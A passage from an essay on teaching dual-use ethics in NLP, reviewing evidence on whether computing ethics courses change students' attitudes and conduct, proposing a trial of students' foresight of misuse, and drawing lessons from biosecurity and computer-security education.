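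Some teachers also worry about politics. Dougherty considers this the most serious objection and accepts that one-sided teaching damages students' trust. The proposed remedy is to ask questions instead of supplying conclusions, and to grade students' reasoning. In a class on dual use, this seems workable for fake reviews but harder for military or police uses, which some students will see as legitimate and others as harmful.

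### Who should teach it?

Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021), in *You Can't Sit With Us*, think computer scientists should not teach ethics by themselves. After reviewing over 100 AI ethics syllabi, they argue that computer science condenses ethics to suit its own methods and neglects the disciplines that have studied such questions for much longer. Students then come to believe in what Raji and colleagues call "ethical unicorns", engineers with a little social awareness who can solve everything themselves. In practice, engineers are often absent when salespeople or executives make the harmful decision. A contributor to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) complains that computer scientists who teach ethics often have minimal training in it, and even less in the study of race.

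The available figures partly support this. According to Weichert and colleagues' summary of Fiesler and colleagues' work, computer science departments offered or co-listed 58% of the courses. But 40 courses had teachers with philosophy degrees and only 26 belonged to philosophy departments, so some philosophers were evidently teaching in other departments. In the European survey, 72% of the universities that taught ethics used teachers with a background in computer science, 44% used people with a background in ethics, and 31% used philosophers. The percentages overlap because respondents could tick several answers, so many universities already involve more than one discipline. But these figures only cover who teaches, and Raji and colleagues also complain about what counts as knowledge in the classroom, so a philosopher who has one session to teach a simplified theory wouldn't satisfy them.

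Computing teachers seem to agree with much of the criticism. *Considerations for Improving Comprehensive Undergraduate Computing Ethics Education* (Barkhuff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 318 of them in the United States. Most thought that a team from several disciplines should teach ethics, both in a separate course and within other courses. Such a team is hard to fund. Goetze notes that a separate course needs only one academic, perhaps part-time, while a programme like Harvard's needs specialists who can work with many courses.

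Goetze accepts the point about unicorns but finds Raji and colleagues' alternative, "transversal" teaching, obscure. Goetze instead distinguishes three degrees of cooperation. Philosophers and data scientists interested in biased data, for example, can work separately and exchange results, work on one project with their own methods, or combine their methods into a new way of doing data science in which justice counts as much as statistical significance. Goetze wants ethics teaching to reach at least the middle degree. A general computer ethics course, like one Goetze taught at Dalhousie University in Canada, usually doesn't, because students learn ethics and programming separately and have to connect the two themselves.

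This objection applies less to a course designed for NLP. The Groningen exercise on labelling emotions, for example, teaches the method and its ethics together, and a computational linguist can teach it well without a philosopher. Raji and colleagues could reply that such a course still shows students only what computational linguists already see, which would be a fair criticism where dual use is concerned. The case of the dissenters' ciphers depended on how fast people could switch to new ones, which neither a linguist nor a philosopher is likely to know.

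Teachers could invite a speaker with practical knowledge, such as someone who has trained activists in digital security. Outside speakers are rare. Of the European universities that taught ethics, 74% seldom or never had guest lecturers from industry, and 84% seldom or never had them from government bodies. Hosting a guest for one session takes far fewer resources than running a joint course, and students can ask the guest about the facts their arguments depend on.

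## Does ethics teaching change what students think and do?

No published controlled study seems to have measured how classes on dual use affect NLP students, and there has been little such teaching to measure. Kaffee and colleagues wrote in 2023 that bringing dual use into university curricula would take a large, coordinated effort, which had not yet happened. Isolated seminars and slides are hard to evaluate together.

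The closest evidence comes from studies of ethics teaching across computing. It is a reasonable substitute for evidence from NLP courses because the students often take the same degrees and the teachers use similar methods, such as role play and lists of stakeholders. One of the studies included an NLP course. But the researchers mostly asked students about ethics in general, so a good result doesn't show whether a student would foresee that an insurer might want to use a depression detector.

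The studies also use very different measures. Student satisfaction is the easiest to measure. Changes in confidence or views are more informative, and evidence of new skills is more informative still. But the teaching is meant to change what people do when they build and release systems, and students can enjoy a class without learning anything or learn a skill they never use.

### Whether students liked it

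In Harvard's pilot of embedded ethics, students filled in a short survey after each session. According to *Embedded EthiCS*, over 80% of students in every course, and over 90% in five courses, agreed the session was interesting. In all but two classes, more than 80% said they would like to learn more about ethics in future computer science courses.

These ratings are good evidence against the idea that programmers resent ethics, but not evidence of learning, since students gave them after a single session and there was no comparison group. Before the pilot, members of the Harvard team taught two elective courses that combined ethics with computing, and noticed that even students committed to ethical reasoning quickly lost sight of it when working on a technical design.

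The evidence from Groningen is of the same kind. Nissim and colleagues call their students' presentations to high school classes an exceptional experience for the students and believe it gave them a sense of responsibility. The research they cite on learning by teaching is about how well people learn material, so it doesn't show that the students became more responsible.

### Whether they became more confident or changed their views

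Teachers at Northeastern University in Boston often meet students who believe that a technology is just a tool, so only its user is to blame for any harm. This belief makes dual use harder to teach. In *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, Kopec, Magnani and colleagues tested whether short units weaken it. In autumn 2021, two teachers ran units of at most two class sessions in five courses, including Natural Language Processing. In the units the paper describes, students listed stakeholders and looked for conflicts between their interests. For homework, students on the AI course imagined the worst that could happen if an application became widely used.

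The researchers published their hypotheses and their rules for excluding responses in advance, so they couldn't choose the most favorable analysis afterwards. Of 416 students, 189 gave usable answers before and after the teaching. Agreement that technology design involves values at many points rose from 3.87 to 4.21 on a five-point scale. Agreement that anything legal is morally permissible fell from 1.80 to 1.61. Agreement with two other statements, on weighing the moral implications of each choice and on consulting experts from other disciplines, rose by 0.08 and 0.07.

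The survey also asked how sure students had been about their choice of subject before they enrolled, an answer that should not have changed. Agreement rose by 0.08 there too, so the two smallest changes could be noise, and only the first two are clearly larger. The first matters most for dual use, and its gain of a third of a point is modest but plausible for one or two classes. Many students had little room to improve, since 64% had already given the strongest possible answer on weighing moral implications.

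Students were much more positive when they rated the units directly. On average, they gave 4.13 to the statement that the unit had improved their ability to notice ethical implications, and 4.03 to the statement that it had motivated them to address such concerns in their careers. To check that students weren't just being polite, the researchers also asked whether the unit had made them better programmers, and the average was only 2.58. This is a weak check, because even a polite student would have little reason to credit an ethics unit with improving their programming. The study also had no comparison group, and its main results combine all five courses, so they don't show how the NLP students responded.

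Diane Horton, Sheila McIlraith and colleagues at the University of Toronto compared students in two programming courses. They taught two units on COVID-19 contact tracing in one of them, an early programming course, where students argued on behalf of an assigned stakeholder, such as health professionals or people who cared most about privacy. The other course had no such units. Students in both courses answered six questions, scored out of 42 in total, about their interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them.

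Somerset's *Notes on* the 2022 paper gives averages that rose from 28.14 to 32.39 for the 217 taught students and from 27.87 to 28.21 for the 624 others. The final gap is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, which is large for two classes. Since the groups started almost level and the comparison group barely changed, news stories about privacy or another term at university can't easily explain the gap.

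The result is still not proof, because the students were not assigned to the courses at random. The course that taught ethics was meant for computer science majors, and 24% of its participants were women, compared with 38% in the other. Its students also knew what their teachers hoped to hear, as students in such studies usually do. The same problem affects the survey in Farghally, Seyam and Ellis (2025), who set ethics assignments in three courses. It partly affects *Ethics Education in Context* (Skirpan, Beard and colleagues, 2018), which used a survey but also looked at examples of students' work.

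The Toronto team then studied whether more units help more. In the abstract of its 2023 paper, in the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations*, the team concludes that a modest number of units, spread over a degree, may be enough to sustain students' attitudes and confidence. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* reports that several units in one semester raised the scores no more than one did, and that the scores fell between semesters but returned to their earlier level with new units.

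The Harvard team had expected ethics units across the curriculum to have a compounding effect. In the Toronto results, further teaching seems to restore students' confidence more than raise it to new levels, although their skill could keep growing after their confidence stops rising. This is a reason for an NLP degree to require the ethics section of a project report in a later term than the introductory session, when that session's effect has begun to wear off.

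### What an index of attitudes can and can't show

Most of these surveys use questions that the teachers wrote themselves, which makes the surveys hard to compare. Padiyath, Guzdial and Ericson built a common questionnaire, the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index. In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025), Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues tested it on two samples of 474 and 464 people in the United States with a computing education. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The average age was 29, and a little over half were undergraduates.

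In the second survey, the researchers also asked whether people had completed a course on computing ethics or professionalism. They estimated how strongly completing one was associated with each part of the index, controlling for student status, ethnicity, gender and age. In the table, 0 means no relationship and higher numbers mean a stronger one.

| Part of the index | Coefficient for ethics training | Statistically significant |
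|---|---|---|
| Personal effectiveness: confidence in recognising and raising ethical issues | 0.30 | Yes |
| System responsiveness: belief that workplaces and colleagues take concerns seriously | 0.27 | Yes |
| Techno-solutionism: belief that technology can solve any problem | 0.17 | Yes |
| Valuing ethics training | 0.11 | Yes |
| Valuing the perspectives of marginalised groups | 0.08 | No (p = 0.07) |

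The survey was taken at a single moment, so it can't separate an effect of the courses from self-selection. People who already care about ethics are more likely to choose such a course, and they would score higher even if it had taught them nothing. The yes-or-no question also didn't distinguish compulsory courses from optional ones. Padiyath and colleagues acknowledge that other factors could influence both the courses people take and their scores, but they still write that ethics education "is developing the very traits" that the profession considers necessary, which is more than their data can support.

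Some of the higher scores may not be good news, either. One item for personal effectiveness is being better informed about ethics than most fellow developers, and anyone who has taken a course could reasonably agree with that, whatever the course was like. System responsiveness is measured by how people rate workplaces' responses when employees raise concerns, so a course that gave students an accurate picture of a bad employer would lower that score.

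The techno-solutionism result is the most worrying for teachers of NLP. One of the items used to measure it is the claim that the right techniques can always correct biases in a data set. Students who have just reduced the bias in a restaurant review program could easily come to believe this. It would make sense to end such an exercise with a case that no technique fixes, such as the accurate depression detector used by an insurer. But self-selection could explain this result too, since people who are optimistic about technology may also be more confident about everything else.

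### Whether they gained a skill

Far fewer researchers have tested what students can do, largely because marking is expensive. Kopec and colleagues wanted to assess students' ethical reasoning, arguments and moral imagination, but didn't have philosophy doctoral students who could mark the work relatively cheaply. Moral imagination is probably the closest of these skills to foreseeing misuse.

Engineering educators have tested students' ethical skills for longer than computing educators have. Padiyath, Guzdial and Ericson (2025), in *Development of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, mention validated instruments such as the Test of Ethical Sensitivity in Science and Engineering, but think computing raises different problems because software spreads so quickly and widely. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology gave engineering students the Defining Issues Test,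 a standard measure of moral reasoning, before and after teaching. Some students took a full-semester ethics course, some had one ethics unit inside an engineering course, and a control class had no ethics teaching. Students who took the full course improved more than those who had the unit, but neither group improved significantly more than the control class.

That result is compatible with the Toronto one, because a student can become more confident about raising ethical issues without reasoning better about them. General moral reasoning may also be the wrong thing to test. Foreseeing misuse is a narrower skill, more like finding bugs, and practice might improve it faster.

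Students may also fail to use what they learned. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* describes an earlier study in which Hedayati-Mehdiabadi gave students on a computing ethics course hypothetical decisions, such as whether to meet a deadline by delivering software that might have bugs. Few referred to the ethical theories they had been taught. This is stronger evidence against courses that start from theory than against NLP exercises, most of which start from a system and the people it affects.

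*Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) reports the pilot that comes closest to testing foresight. In it, 15 students at a German university considered a chatbot that would give students academic guidance, career advice and emotional support. They reflected on the risks and wrote recommendations for the university's administrators. The exercise resembles those for dual use, but the pilot had no comparison group of untaught students, and because the chatbot was hypothetical, nobody could check later whether the students had been right.

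### Whether they decide and act differently

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that raised ethical questions. The researchers first explicitly told some participants, but not the control group, to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics. Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), the team's university, that there was no significant difference between the two groups.

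The ACL adopted the ACM's code of ethics in 2020, so the result matters for NLP. It suggests that giving people a list of principles won't change their decisions. It is much weaker evidence about teaching, because reading a code for a few minutes is not a class, and an experiment of this size could miss a small effect. The participants also said what they would do in imaginary cases, where they gave up nothing by choosing the right answer.

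The researchers did find one difference. According to It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website that reviews research on software development, participants who knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would do the same. The sample was very small, and people who remember such stories may already care more about ethics. Still, the finding gives some support to Fort's use of newspaper articles and to the wider preference for real cases in teaching dual use.

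The Toronto team has come closest to observing students at work. In a 2024 paper, it examined whether students who had taken the units learned more about ethics on their own, recognised ethical issues in their work placements, and found the units helpful in dealing with them. Horton told the university, for *U of T initiative encourages computer science students to incorporate ethics*, that the students were "better able to identify ethical issues arising in their work". In the paper's abstract, the team wrote more cautiously that the results suggest a positive impact and that further assessment is needed.

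Some of the students' comments on the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative* page describe things they did. One intern added accessibility features that nobody had asked for. Another, a data engineer, recognised that some data might be personal and handled it more carefully. These are the outcomes teachers hope for, but the programme chose which comments to publish. The surveys also depend on what students remember and report. A student who has taken the units may notice more problems, or may just call more of the same events ethical problems.

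For *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Mohamed Abdalla and colleagues asked 129 students and recent graduates what mattered in their job search. Pay ranked highest, with an average rank of 2.31. Ethical concerns came last of the six factors, at 5.01, behind professional development, work-life balance, location and workplace culture. About 65% of respondents had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

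The researchers then looked for conflicts between respondents' concerns and their job applications. If a respondent was worried about an issue, such as military use of their work, and had applied to a company involved in it, the survey showed them examples. Only 55% of these respondents said they were now less likely to apply. About a fifth of those who would not change their minds said that prestige and pay mattered more. Others said that somebody else would take the job, or that managers or lawmakers were responsible. Some feared they would not find any job.

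Teachers of dual use will recognise these answers. A class could use the case of the dissenters' ciphers to practise answering the argument that someone else would do it anyway. The survey also found that respondents underestimated how many people in the field shared their concerns, which a class discussion could correct. Thirty percent of the fourth-year students and recent graduates were concerned about military use of their work, but they thought that only 17% of people in the field were. For strong concern about privacy, the actual figure was 22% and the estimate was 1%. People who believe that no colleague agrees with them are less likely to speak up.

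The study doesn't show that ethics teaching fails. Almost all of its respondents had been taught ethics, and those who hadn't might have ranked it even lower. The sample was also small and made up of volunteers. Choosing an employer is only one kind of conduct, and someone who joins a large company for the money might still persuade a team not to release a model.

The sociologist Erin Cech found a more discouraging pattern in engineering. Her *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014) used surveys to follow more than 300 students at a large state university, an elite technical school, a liberal arts college and an engineering-only college, according to NSPE's *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014). Their concern for public welfare declined during the degree. UNC Charlotte's summary adds that this concern didn't return among those who went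 into engineering jobs, and that students saw ethical and social issues as less central to their programmes than mathematics and science.

Some of the decline may come from students getting older and needing a salary. But Cech connects it to the culture of the programmes, which would help explain why the Toronto scores fell between semesters. A student who spends two hours on ethics and the rest of the year being marked on accuracy learns that the department values accuracy more. The survey covered engineering students more than a decade ago, so a current NLP programme may do better, but no similar study seems to have followed NLP students through their degrees.

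### Where the evidence thins out

The table orders the measures from the easiest to collect to the one that matters most.

| Measure | Main evidence | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Harvard pilot, in *Embedded EthiCS* | None | Over 80% found the sessions interesting |
| Confidence and interest | Toronto units, in Somerset | Yes, but not random | Up by about 4 points out of 42 |
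| Skill | Moral reasoning of engineering students | Yes | No significant gain over the control class |
| Choices in imaginary cases | McNamara and colleagues | Yes | Reading a code made no difference |
| Conduct at work | Toronto placements | Students who had not taken the units | Positive, by the students' own account |
| Foreseeing real misuse | None found | | |

There is fairly good evidence that a short, well-taught unit raises students' confidence for a few months. Only a few studies measure other outcomes, and their results conflict. None of them compares students' predictions with what later happened.

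The main gap in the evidence is transfer, meaning whether students use what they learn in class in their later work. Dougherty says the embedded ethics movement's deepest claim is that its graduates reason ethically about the systems they build, but that, as far as he knows, nobody has tested this for theory courses. He asks whether students who discuss ethics after a proof raise ethical points in their next technical course. The same question is open for NLP, so it is too early to say which form of teaching works best. Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025) say in *AI Governance in Higher Education* that the field lacks robust evidence on this, though they also report that ethics teaching is most effective within technical courses.

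### A trial of foresight

A trial could test whether students who have been taught ethics foresee more real misuses than students who have not. Each student would read short descriptions of three language technologies that companies had just released, and list up to five ways someone might misuse each one in the next 18 months. After 18 months, a panel that had not seen the lists would collect documented misuses from news reports, court cases and the companies' own disclosures. Each student's score would be the share of these misuses that the student had listed.

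The limit of five matters because a student who listed fifty misuses would get several right by luck. The systems have to be new because students may already have read about older scandals. Some misuses will stay hidden, as may have happened with GPT-2, and correct predictions of them will not count. This affects both groups, but it could slightly lower the taught students' scores relative to the others if they are better at predicting misuses that are hard to detect, like the insurer's. The panel could reduce the problem by asking security researchers and affected groups what they had seen.

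A random half of the seminar groups in an introductory NLP course would have a session on dual use in the fourth week, and all students would take the test in the tenth. The other groups would have an equally lively session on something else, such as a role play about a technical decision, because students may respond to novelty. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), in which students discussed ethics in groups with AI agents, acknowledges that a comparison with earlier lectures can't rule out this effect.

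The number of students needed in each half depends on d, the expected difference between the halves in standard deviations. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

If the effect were as large as the one on confidence in Toronto (d of about 0.6), 44 students in each half would be enough. A skill probably improves less than confidence does, and with d at 0.3, each half would need 175 students. Students in the same seminar also influence one another, so their results aren't fully independent. If each seminar has 25 students and 5% of the variation in scores lies between seminars, each half needs 2.2 times as many students, or about 385. Rounded up to whole seminars, that makes 32 seminars and 800 students in total.

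Few universities have 800 NLP students in a year, so several would have to take part. This is feasible, as the trial in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) had ethical approval at all 19, with the University of Michigan's review board acting for 11 of them. Marking would be the main burden. Eight hundred students could produce 12,000 predictions, and two markers who each spent half a minute on every prediction would need about 200 hours in total. The markers shouldn't know which students had taken the session.

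The researchers could also let a random half of each group use a language model during the test. If taught and untaught students did equally well with the model, teachers could spend less time listing misuses and more time judging which are likely and serious.

The same trial could test whether students apply what they learned in later work. In the following term, they would build a project, and nobody would mention ethics to them. The researchers would then check whether students published the trained model or only the code, and whether the README on GitHub warned about malicious uses. This wouldn't rely on self-reports, and it would put students in the situation where Harvard's teachers saw even committed students forget about ethics. The comparison groups would have their session on dual use after handing in their projects, so that everyone was taught eventually. If the taught students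 foresaw more misuses but published their models just as freely as the comparison groups, more sessions on foresight would probably not help, and the department would do better to require a release plan with every project.

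## What happened when biology and computer security taught dual use?

Nobody has yet tested whether NLP students learn to foresee misuse, but two other fields have taught something similar for longer. Since the early 2000s, some life scientists have tried to add dual use to university courses and have counted how often they succeeded. Computer security teachers have students attack systems to learn how to defend them, and critics worry that students might misuse the skill.

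### Why biologists took it up

In 2001, researchers at an Australian laboratory who were working on a contraceptive vaccine to control wild mice added a gene to a mouse virus. The altered virus turned out to be deadlier than the original, even in immune mice. In 2002, scientists assembled the genome of the poliovirus from short pieces of synthetic DNA, which raised fears that someone could build a dangerous virus from its published sequence. In *Toward a collaborative, collective and integrative international CBRN security education*, a paper on teaching about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, Magne, Ibbotson and colleagues trace the debate on dual use in biology to these two cases.

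A US advisory board later defined "dual use research of concern" as research that can reasonably be expected to produce knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply, with broad consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. This definition has a threshold, which the NLP definitions lack, so it would have been an answer to the language-generation researcher who brought up matches and hammers. But people still have to judge where the threshold lies. *Unmet Expectations* (Greene, Relman and Palmer, 2025) mentions a study in which experts disagreed widely about how much of synthetic biology has dual-use potential.

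Supporters of teaching dual use argued that scientists who know about misuse can discuss it with security officials on better terms. According to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, they also hoped to build a culture of responsibility. The member states of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, singled out education in 2011 when they agreed to review new science every year.

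### How many degrees covered it

The best early figures come from surveys by researchers at Bradford, Exeter and other universities, who read course descriptions online and contacted staff where they could. The National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, compiled them in *Challenges and Opportunities for Education About Dual Use Issues* (2011). In the table, biosecurity means protection against deliberate misuse of biological material, while biosafety, a much more common subject, means preventing accidents.

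| Where | Courses examined | Teaching on biosecurity | Teaching on dual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 142 | 3 optional modules | About 20% mentioned it |
| United Kingdom | 57 | 1 course covered it | 8 courses |
| Japan | 197 | 3 modules | 94 discussed misuse of science, seldom by this name |
| Israel | 35, all on biosafety or bioethics | No module | Not reported |

The European figure of 20% for dual use is a minimum. About another 23% of the courses made no reference to it, and the descriptions of the rest were too vague to tell, so the true share could be as high as 77%. The number of modules is more reliable, because a university would normally list a whole module. Only the universities of Vienna and Uppsala and the Jagiellonian University in Poland had a biosecurity module, while 68 of the 142 courses had a bioethics module.

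In the Japanese survey, nearly half of the courses discussed how people could misuse science, yet 17 of the 24 staff who answered the researchers' questions didn't know the term "dual use" as applied to the life sciences. A search for the term alone would have missed most of this teaching. Likewise, none of the 230 ethics education programmes listed in a UNESCO database had "dual use" as a keyword.

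### What scientists knew

Awareness was low among working scientists too. In 2009 the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science published a survey sent to 10,000 of the association's members in the life sciences, about a fifth of whom replied. Of those who replied, 16% thought their own research had dual-use potential, and 15% had changed something because of such concerns, such as what they published or whom they worked with. While 68% supported lectures for students, only 55% wanted institutions to make training compulsory, and 86% thought the head of a laboratory should be the main person to train its staff. People who answer a survey on dual use are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so these figures are likely to overstate awareness in the profession.

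*Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, an account of discussions among researchers in Switzerland, reports that those who handled infectious agents already considered security when they designed experiments. In other areas, participants thought awareness of potential misuse was low, even among biosafety officers and institute managers. Graduate students said their degrees had covered scientific integrity and biosafety but never misuse.

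The most recent survey suggests that the gap persists. In early 2022, Greene, Relman and Palmer questioned researchers who manipulate DNA or RNA at a leading American university. They asked each participant about only one of the three kinds of risk in WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022).

| Kind of risk | Had formal training on it | Felt at least unofficially responsible for considering it |
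|---|---|---|
| Accidents in the laboratory | 70% | 71% |
| Deliberate misuse of material | 13% | 82% |
| Publishing information that others could misuse | 7% | 93% |

Only 33 to 37 people answered about each kind of risk, so 7% is two or three people, and the small differences in the last column mean little. But the gap in training is far too wide to be chance, and people felt most responsible for the kind of risk they had the least training in.

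Greene and colleagues also asked how often a typical scientist should consider each risk and how often participants did so themselves. Of the 24 students, postdocs and staff who answered about deliberate misuse, only one considered it as often as they thought a typical scientist should. The most common answer was that they never considered it. Most participants said that their laboratory never or almost never discussed misuse at its meetings. This contrasts with the 2009 survey, in which most scientists wanted laboratory heads to do the training, although the two surveys sampled different people.

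### What slowed biology down

Lack of awareness partly perpetuated itself, because professors who have never heard of dual use don't ask for it in the curriculum and can't teach it. Participants from many countries at a National Research Council workshop in Warsaw in November 2009 thought lack of awareness was perhaps the most serious obstacle. Even scientists who knew the term often felt it had nothing to do with their own work.

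Organisers tried to get round this by training teachers first. The World Health Organization rebuilt a biosafety programme for trainers whose original version one participant called "death by PowerPoint", and asked participants in the new version to run at least two sessions a year at home. The University of Bradford trained small groups of lecturers by video. The workshop's organisers planned to copy a scheme in which American biology teachers spend a week on teaching methods. That scheme had trained over 250 people, who together taught more than 100,000 students a year. Training a few hundred teachers is cheaper than reaching every student, but it works only if their departments give them time to teach.

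Many departments did not teach dual use. Curricula were full, and research universities often gave staff little reward for teaching well. Supervisors told students, directly or indirectly, to concentrate on their experiments. One participant in Warsaw would have needed permission from the ministry of education to add the subject. Others worried that talk of weapons would put young people off biology, and advised starting with the benefits of science. Some students at the University of Washington similarly complained about gloomy value scenarios.

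Much of the material also didn't suit its intended audience. It referred to American laws and the 2001 anthrax letters, and most of it was in English. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *An Introduction to Biorisk Management and Dual Use in the Life Sciences* (2012) describes a joint project in Pakistan that wrote a teaching volume for local scientists and surveyed hundreds of students and young practitioners from almost 40% of the country's institutes that offer higher education in the life sciences. London Metropolitan University later produced cartoons about dual use in 14 languages.

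Funding was also a problem. Participants in Warsaw could name many good projects that had stopped when the grant ran out. Four foundations had paid for much of the most creative work of the 2000s, and by the time of the report only one of them, the Wellcome Trust, was still funding work on dual use. The problem has not gone away. The International Biological Security Education Network, which London Metropolitan University founded in February 2024, also began with a grant from a charitable trust. Magne and colleagues write that without formal government policy, teaching depends on individual commitment.

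The training figures from 2022 support the same explanation. Laboratories require biosafety training, and most researchers have had it. American funders have required some grant holders to train in responsible conduct since 1989, yet few of the researchers surveyed had been trained on misuse. In *The Need for Biosecurity Education in Biotechnology Curricula*, Lee, Chen and Marwaha (2023) consider current biosecurity programmes inadequate and propose 17 specific competencies for biotechnology students, which funders could require.

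Minehata, Sture and colleagues (2013), in *Promoting Education of Dual-Use Issues for Life Scientists*, recognized that good materials would not be enough. Their plan was to survey existing courses, develop teaching materials and train teachers, then win over journal editors and funding bodies, and finally share what works between countries. Biologists have made good progress on the first steps, with online courses, handbooks, a risk assessment game and, in Kenya, a bachelor's degree in biosafety and biosecurity. Winning over editors and funders, the step that could have made the rest compulsory, seems to have lagged behind. Millett, Dando and Shang (2024), in *Biological Security Education Needs Constant and Systematic Promotion*, still describe the efforts as fragmented, with wide variation in focus, format and content. UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, also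 finds that training often overlooks the subject.

Teams in iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology, had to consider the security implications of their projects as early as 2010. In 2021 the organisers added workshops on dual use. According to *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research*, 15 teams identified a dual-use risk in their own project that year. One had attended one of the new workshops and three had been to similar ones run by local associations, so the other 11 apparently noticed the risk without either. These figures don't include teams that missed a risk in their project, but they suggest that requiring students to consider security implications may matter as much as teaching them about dual use.

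We don't know whether any of this teaching prevented harm. The participants in Warsaw expected this, and warned that funders' demand for numbers would lead people to count enrolled students because that is easy. Evaluations of ethics teaching in computing have the same weakness.

### Teaching students to attack

Computer security easily fitted misuse into its curriculum because misuse is the field's subject. Programmers mostly check that a system does what it should, while attackers look for anything else it can be made to do. Students practise the attacker's approach. They typically get a deliberately weak system, find the flaw, explain it in a report and repair it. They can also use these skills in a legitimate job, since companies pay "penetration testers" to attack their systems with permission and report what they find.

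One objection is that the same lessons equip criminals. This was argued publicly in 2003, when the University of Calgary in Canada announced a course in which students would write computer viruses. Antivirus companies protested that people can learn to defend against viruses without making new ones. The university went ahead with the course, but restricted admission and used a closed laboratory.

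Teachers usually reply that anyone can find this knowledge online. That is true, but a course also presents the material in a sensible order and gives students help when they are stuck, which benefits a dishonest student as much as an honest one. A better reply is that nearly all the students will defend systems or do something unrelated, and determined criminals have other ways to learn. Whether that makes the course worthwhile depends on how much the defenders gain from having attacked something, which may well differ between finding a flaw in a practice system and writing a working virus.

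Courses use several safeguards against different risks. Students often sign an agreement to attack only the machines they have been assigned, and they can be disciplined for breaking it. The agreement won't stop someone who intends to break the law, but students who sign it can't claim they didn't know the rules. An isolated laboratory, with no connection to the university's network or the internet, keeps experiments from escaping, but it can't stop students from misusing what they have learned.

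Computer security courses teach norms that students are meant to follow after the course ends. The main one is to get permission before accessing a system. Under the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, which the ACL adopted in 2020, members should access computing systems only when authorised or when compelled by the public good. Another norm is coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair, often 90 days, before publishing. Students can follow either rule without having studied ethical theory.

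There seems to be no good evidence on how many students go on to misuse what they learned, and it would be very hard to get. Suppose one in 1,000 computing graduates commits a computer crime, and a course that teaches attacks doubles the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would have to follow about 23,500 students who took the course and as many who did not. They would also have to find out about the crimes, and the best-trained offenders may be the least likely to be caught. The absence of known scandals is therefore some evidence against a large effect, but a small one could easily go unnoticed.

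### What NLP can borrow

The most useful finding from biology for NLP teachers may be that the risk of releasing information is harder to deal with late in a project. Greene and colleagues asked about 30 people to rate this burden at different stages on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.39 at the design stage and 3.29 during writing and publication, when people have finished the work and want credit for it. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that an ethics section in a final report comes at the worst time. It would be better for NLP students to say in their project proposal what they intend to release, and then return to the question in the report.

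The first step in biology was a survey of courses, and NLP has not had one. As Japan's experience suggests, an NLP survey should look for classes on censorship, fake reviews or surveillance, whatever the teacher calls them. It would also give later surveys a baseline.

NLP has no equivalent of biosafety training, which the council's committee saw as a ready-made way to teach dual use. Newcomers to a laboratory must take this training because they could infect themselves or others, so it also reaches technicians who never attend an ethics lecture. The nearest equivalent in a university is perhaps the account that students need to use the department's powerful computers. A department could require a short session on misuse before granting one. This would reach students with larger projects, but not those whose models are small enough to run on their own laptops.

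Checklists work less well in NLP than in biology. The Netherlands Biosecurity Office offers scientists a "Dual-Use Quickscan", and Greene and colleagues expect most projects to pass it easily and only a few to need a closer look, as should happen with a screening test. The broad questions that Kaffee and colleagues put to NLP researchers are less good at picking out the risky projects, because researchers working on model security usually have to answer yes to all of them. Biology has lists of dangerous agents, which make it easier to write questions that most people can answer with a no. No such list exists for language technology, where the same model can summarise a novel or sort messages for the secret police.

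Biology's advantage here is smaller than it seems, though, because its lists mainly cover microbes. Research on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, can have dual-use potential without involving a dangerous pathogen, and so can computer models of how a virus works. The 2022 survey found the least training on this kind of risk, where the danger lies in information. NLP's risks are also of this kind, so biology's experience is more discouraging for NLP than the figures for laboratory accidents suggest.

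NLP teachers can borrow attack exercises from computer security, as they already do when one team builds a detector and another tries to get past it. They can also borrow classroom safeguards, such as having students agree to attack only one another's systems and keep the trained models on a university server. The norm of getting permission is useful well beyond attacks. Samaritans Radar would have violated it, and so would a classifier built from a forum's posts without the members' agreement.

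Disclosure is harder to transfer to NLP because it depends on somebody being able to repair the flaw. A company can change its spam filter within 90 days if a student reports a way round it. But if a student finds that people's writing gives away their sexual orientation, there is no company to notify, and those people can't easily write differently. The rule of waiting and then publishing doesn't prepare NLP students for findings like this, so they need practice in deciding what to leave unpublished.

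The law also helps security teachers more than it helps NLP teachers. Most countries forbid breaking into someone else's computer, so a security student can usually tell when an exercise has become a crime. Much misuse of language technology breaks no such clear rule. For example, an insurer that scores applicants' posts for depression may be acting legally, depending on the country. NLP students therefore can't rely on the law to judge a use, and their teachers have to spend more class time on whether it is right.

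The physical difference between biology and NLP matters most after release. Someone who reads a paper about a virus still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to make one, and licensed laboratories control some of these. Someone who downloads a trained language model already has a working system. They can copy it and change its behaviour on an ordinary computer without joining a laboratory, enrolling on a course or signing anything.

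## Which makers of language technology does formal training miss?

Kaffee and colleagues think that learning about dual use should be a core part of every researcher's training, but they note that courses miss the many people who build language tools without formal research training. They therefore recommend combining education with other measures. Their survey of the field also suggests that researchers who worry about misuse often do little about it.

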